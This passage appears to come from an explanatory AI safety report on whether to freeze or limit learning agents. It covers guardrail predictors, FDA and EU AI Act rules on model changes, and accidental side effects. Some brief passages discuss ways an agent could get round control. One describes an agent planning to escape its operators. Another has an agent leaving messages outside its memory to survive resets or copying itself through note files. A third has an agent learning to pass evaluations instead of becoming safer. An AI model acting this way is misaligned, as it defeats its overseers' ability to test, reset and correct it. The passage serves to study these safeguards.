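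The Predictor can then act as a guardrail for an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and the system permits the patch only if the estimates stay within preset limits. In the version by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if the system withholds it.

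Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would let a serious harm through. To do that, it would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They compare Predictors that fit the training data equally well. If R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any such group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share, then

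probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C should both be small, but they don't measure either.

The theorem covers hidden goals in the Predictor but not gaps in its data. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest mistakes, and say their theorems don't establish whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. The guardrail can therefore fail to block an affordance that the Predictor doesn't model, even if the Predictor is perfectly honest.

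However, the Predictor should handle unfamiliar inventions better than a short list of operators would. It aims to average over every theory that fits the data, giving more weight to the more probable ones. If one theory predicts a 90 percent chance of harm from a new device and an equally probable theory predicts none, the average is 45 percent, so a cautious guardrail would block the device. A question can also describe what the agent has just built, so the Predictor can take new inventions into account even though its weights are fixed. All this helps only if at least one plausible theory includes the hazard and the network comes close to the correct average.

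Bengio and colleagues also treat releasing a prediction as an action with its own effects. Users of a hospital model built this way could therefore ask what would happen with and without a particular warning.

### Rules about changes

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defined a "locked" algorithm, its version of a frozen model, as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. Locking suits medical approval because patients get the device that the regulator assessed, and freezing suits CodeBot for the same reason.

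A locked device can't improve with new data, so the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022. In a plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that the act assumes a clear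 line between development and deployment. That is broadly fair, but the exception for planned changes allows some learning after deployment.

A provider will find it difficult to describe changes in advance if its agent makes its own tools. A narrow plan, such as retraining on new scans from the same machine, gives a regulator something definite to assess. A plan under which "the agent will write scripts as needed" would cover almost any composed affordance, so the regulator would learn very little from it. No plan can list unmodelled affordances, because the provider doesn't know about them.

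Rules about changes to a product can also miss changes around it. In the intensive care simulation by Vaid and colleagues, two models running at the same time made each other less accurate by changing what happened to patients. Neither model had changed, so a rule covering only modifications would not have required a new assessment. Still, several fixed hospital models kept working well for many months. For a device that makes one kind of prediction and takes no actions, locking the model between planned updates is a sensible default.

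### Accidents that a poor model can't predict

A more basic objection to proposals that restrict a model's knowledge is that an agent can still cause an effect that its action model omits, even though it can't plan to use that effect. If the workshop robot's model contained no levers, the robot would never choose to snap a handle with one, but the handle would still snap if the robot happened to push too hard. The omission rules out plans that rely on the effect but leaves those that cause it by accident. A poor model may therefore reduce an agent's ability to predict effects more than its ability to cause them.

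*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects real and hypothetical examples of such side effects. A self-driving car might speed through puddles and soak pedestrians because its model leaves out splashing. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The paper lists the qualification and ramification problems among the reasons designers can't prevent such accidents by writing a complete model.

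In another of their examples, by contrast, the gap mainly limited what self-driving cars could do. The cars, in Boston, stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and wouldn't move. Engineers later added the missing knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds. People are more likely to report accidents than missed opportunities, so a collection like this can't show which is more common.

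In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues show how a planner can avoid damage that its model represents. They count a plan's change to a fluent (a fact that can change over time) as a side effect if the change isn't part of the goal. In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. If the truck takes the direct route, it prevents a beaver and a raccoon from reaching three places they might want to go. The truck can also clean up to three squares. A planner that takes the animals' goals into account finds a plan that blocks only one of the three places.

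This works because the model has fluents for oil and describes how oil blocks animals. Without them, the direct route would appear harmless to the animals, and the planner would have no reason to clean anything. If the model were frozen, the truck would leak oil on every trip.

A richer model doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) argues that someone who writes a small model by hand usually writes the goal at the same time, so the two fit together. Someone who uses a large model learned from data may not know what it contains. They might tell a robot to cross a room without mentioning the vase in its way, and expect it to avoid the vase anyway. The model may predict that the vase will break, but the planner won't prevent this unless it is told that the vase matters. For a small job in a closed workshop,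 a modest model that its author has thought through may therefore be safer than a large one.

Defenders of limited models can also point out that the worst scenarios involve deliberate harm. An agent carrying out a long plan to escape its operators' control needs to predict the result of each step, so a poor model would hinder it. The objection to limited models concerns breakages, oil leaks and other accidents, which an agent can cause without foresight. How much a limited model helps therefore depends on which danger is greater. For a household robot, accidents are probably the greater danger, which is a reason against limiting its model.

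Some of the repairs that Saisubramanian and colleagues review would work even with a frozen action model. In one, people tell the agent which actions had bad results, and the agent learns a penalty for those actions without changing its predictions of their effects. It may then give up performance, up to a fixed limit, to avoid the penalties. For example, if a car is penalized for driving through puddles, its fastest route takes 20 minutes, and the allowance is 2 minutes, it picks the route with the fewest puddles among those that take up to 22 minutes. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this method unsuitable for serious dangers because the task still comes first.

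Another repair is for people to change the surroundings to suit the agent, for instance by moving a rug out of its way. This method is unsuitable if the agent's model and behaviour change often. That is an argument for freezing the model, since people can learn a fixed agent's habits and arrange a room around them. This advantage would shrink if the agent kept rearranging the room itself.

### Freezing more, or allowing limited change

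If an agent can still change too much with frozen weights, developers could also freeze its memory, skills and tools. This would close the most obvious gap, because the robot could no longer read yesterday's note about the wedged bar. But the agent would also lose much of what agents gain from experience, such as the skills that GPT-6 Luna wrote and revised in the experiments by Tao and colleagues.

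A compromise is to let the agent learn for a while, then freeze its library along with its weights and test them together, as Tao and colleagues did. Evaluators would again have a fixed system to examine, but it would become less useful as its tasks grew less like those it had learned from.

An agent that can write to a shared folder or a website can leave information there before a complete reset and find it again the next day. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised could have served this purpose. To freeze an agent's memory, a developer must restrict where it can write as well as delete its files. The agent's changes to its surroundings also survive a reset, so it may start the next day with an open drawer or a working ramp even if it has no record of how they got there.

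Another approach allows learning but keeps the changes small and readable. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours this approach because developers could delete an agent's notes if its behaviour drifted too far. Its authors hope that companies won't publicly release agents that can learn without limit. They also mention that agents whose weights do change could get a little extra training each day to restore their intended character. But an agent that stores all it has learned in ordinary text files could copy itself more easily, because the files could give another model the same habits without anyone stealing weights.

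Limits on drift would put a number on how much a model may change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a deployed model should stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and that a larger change should trigger a new test. Choosing what to measure is difficult. A measure based on weights would show no change in an agent that had written a thousand new skills. Counting the words in its notes wouldn't be much better, because a single line about levers can enable the agent to open every stuck drawer. Measuring behaviour on a set of tasks comes closer to what matters, but only if the set includes the kinds of task that the new knowledge affects.

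The Initiative also suggests separating stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from parts that learn. A language model with fixed weights and a separate notes file already has this structure. But the notes can still change what the model does, so the separation protects the weights better than the behaviour. For networks whose weights change, researchers might identify the internal features that produce refusals and check after every update that those features still work. That would be faster than testing many prompts, but current methods for finding such features rely on the network staying the same.

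Re-testing is the most practical of these remedies, provided it is triggered at the right time. One possible trigger is surprise, as in HYDRA, which looks for a fault in its model when events differ too much from its predictions. This would detect the snapped handle but not a composed affordance, because everything may go as predicted when an agent builds a powerful tool from familiar parts. Developers therefore also need a trigger that responds to new tools, new permissions and new places to store information.

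Testing an agent that learns can change how it behaves. The Initiative warns that the agent might learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by copying the agent with its current memory, testing the copy and then deleting the copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers regular tests of this sort during deployment and expects them to be expensive. Developers could limit the expense by testing most often when an agent is gaining new tools quickly, and less often when its work is routine.
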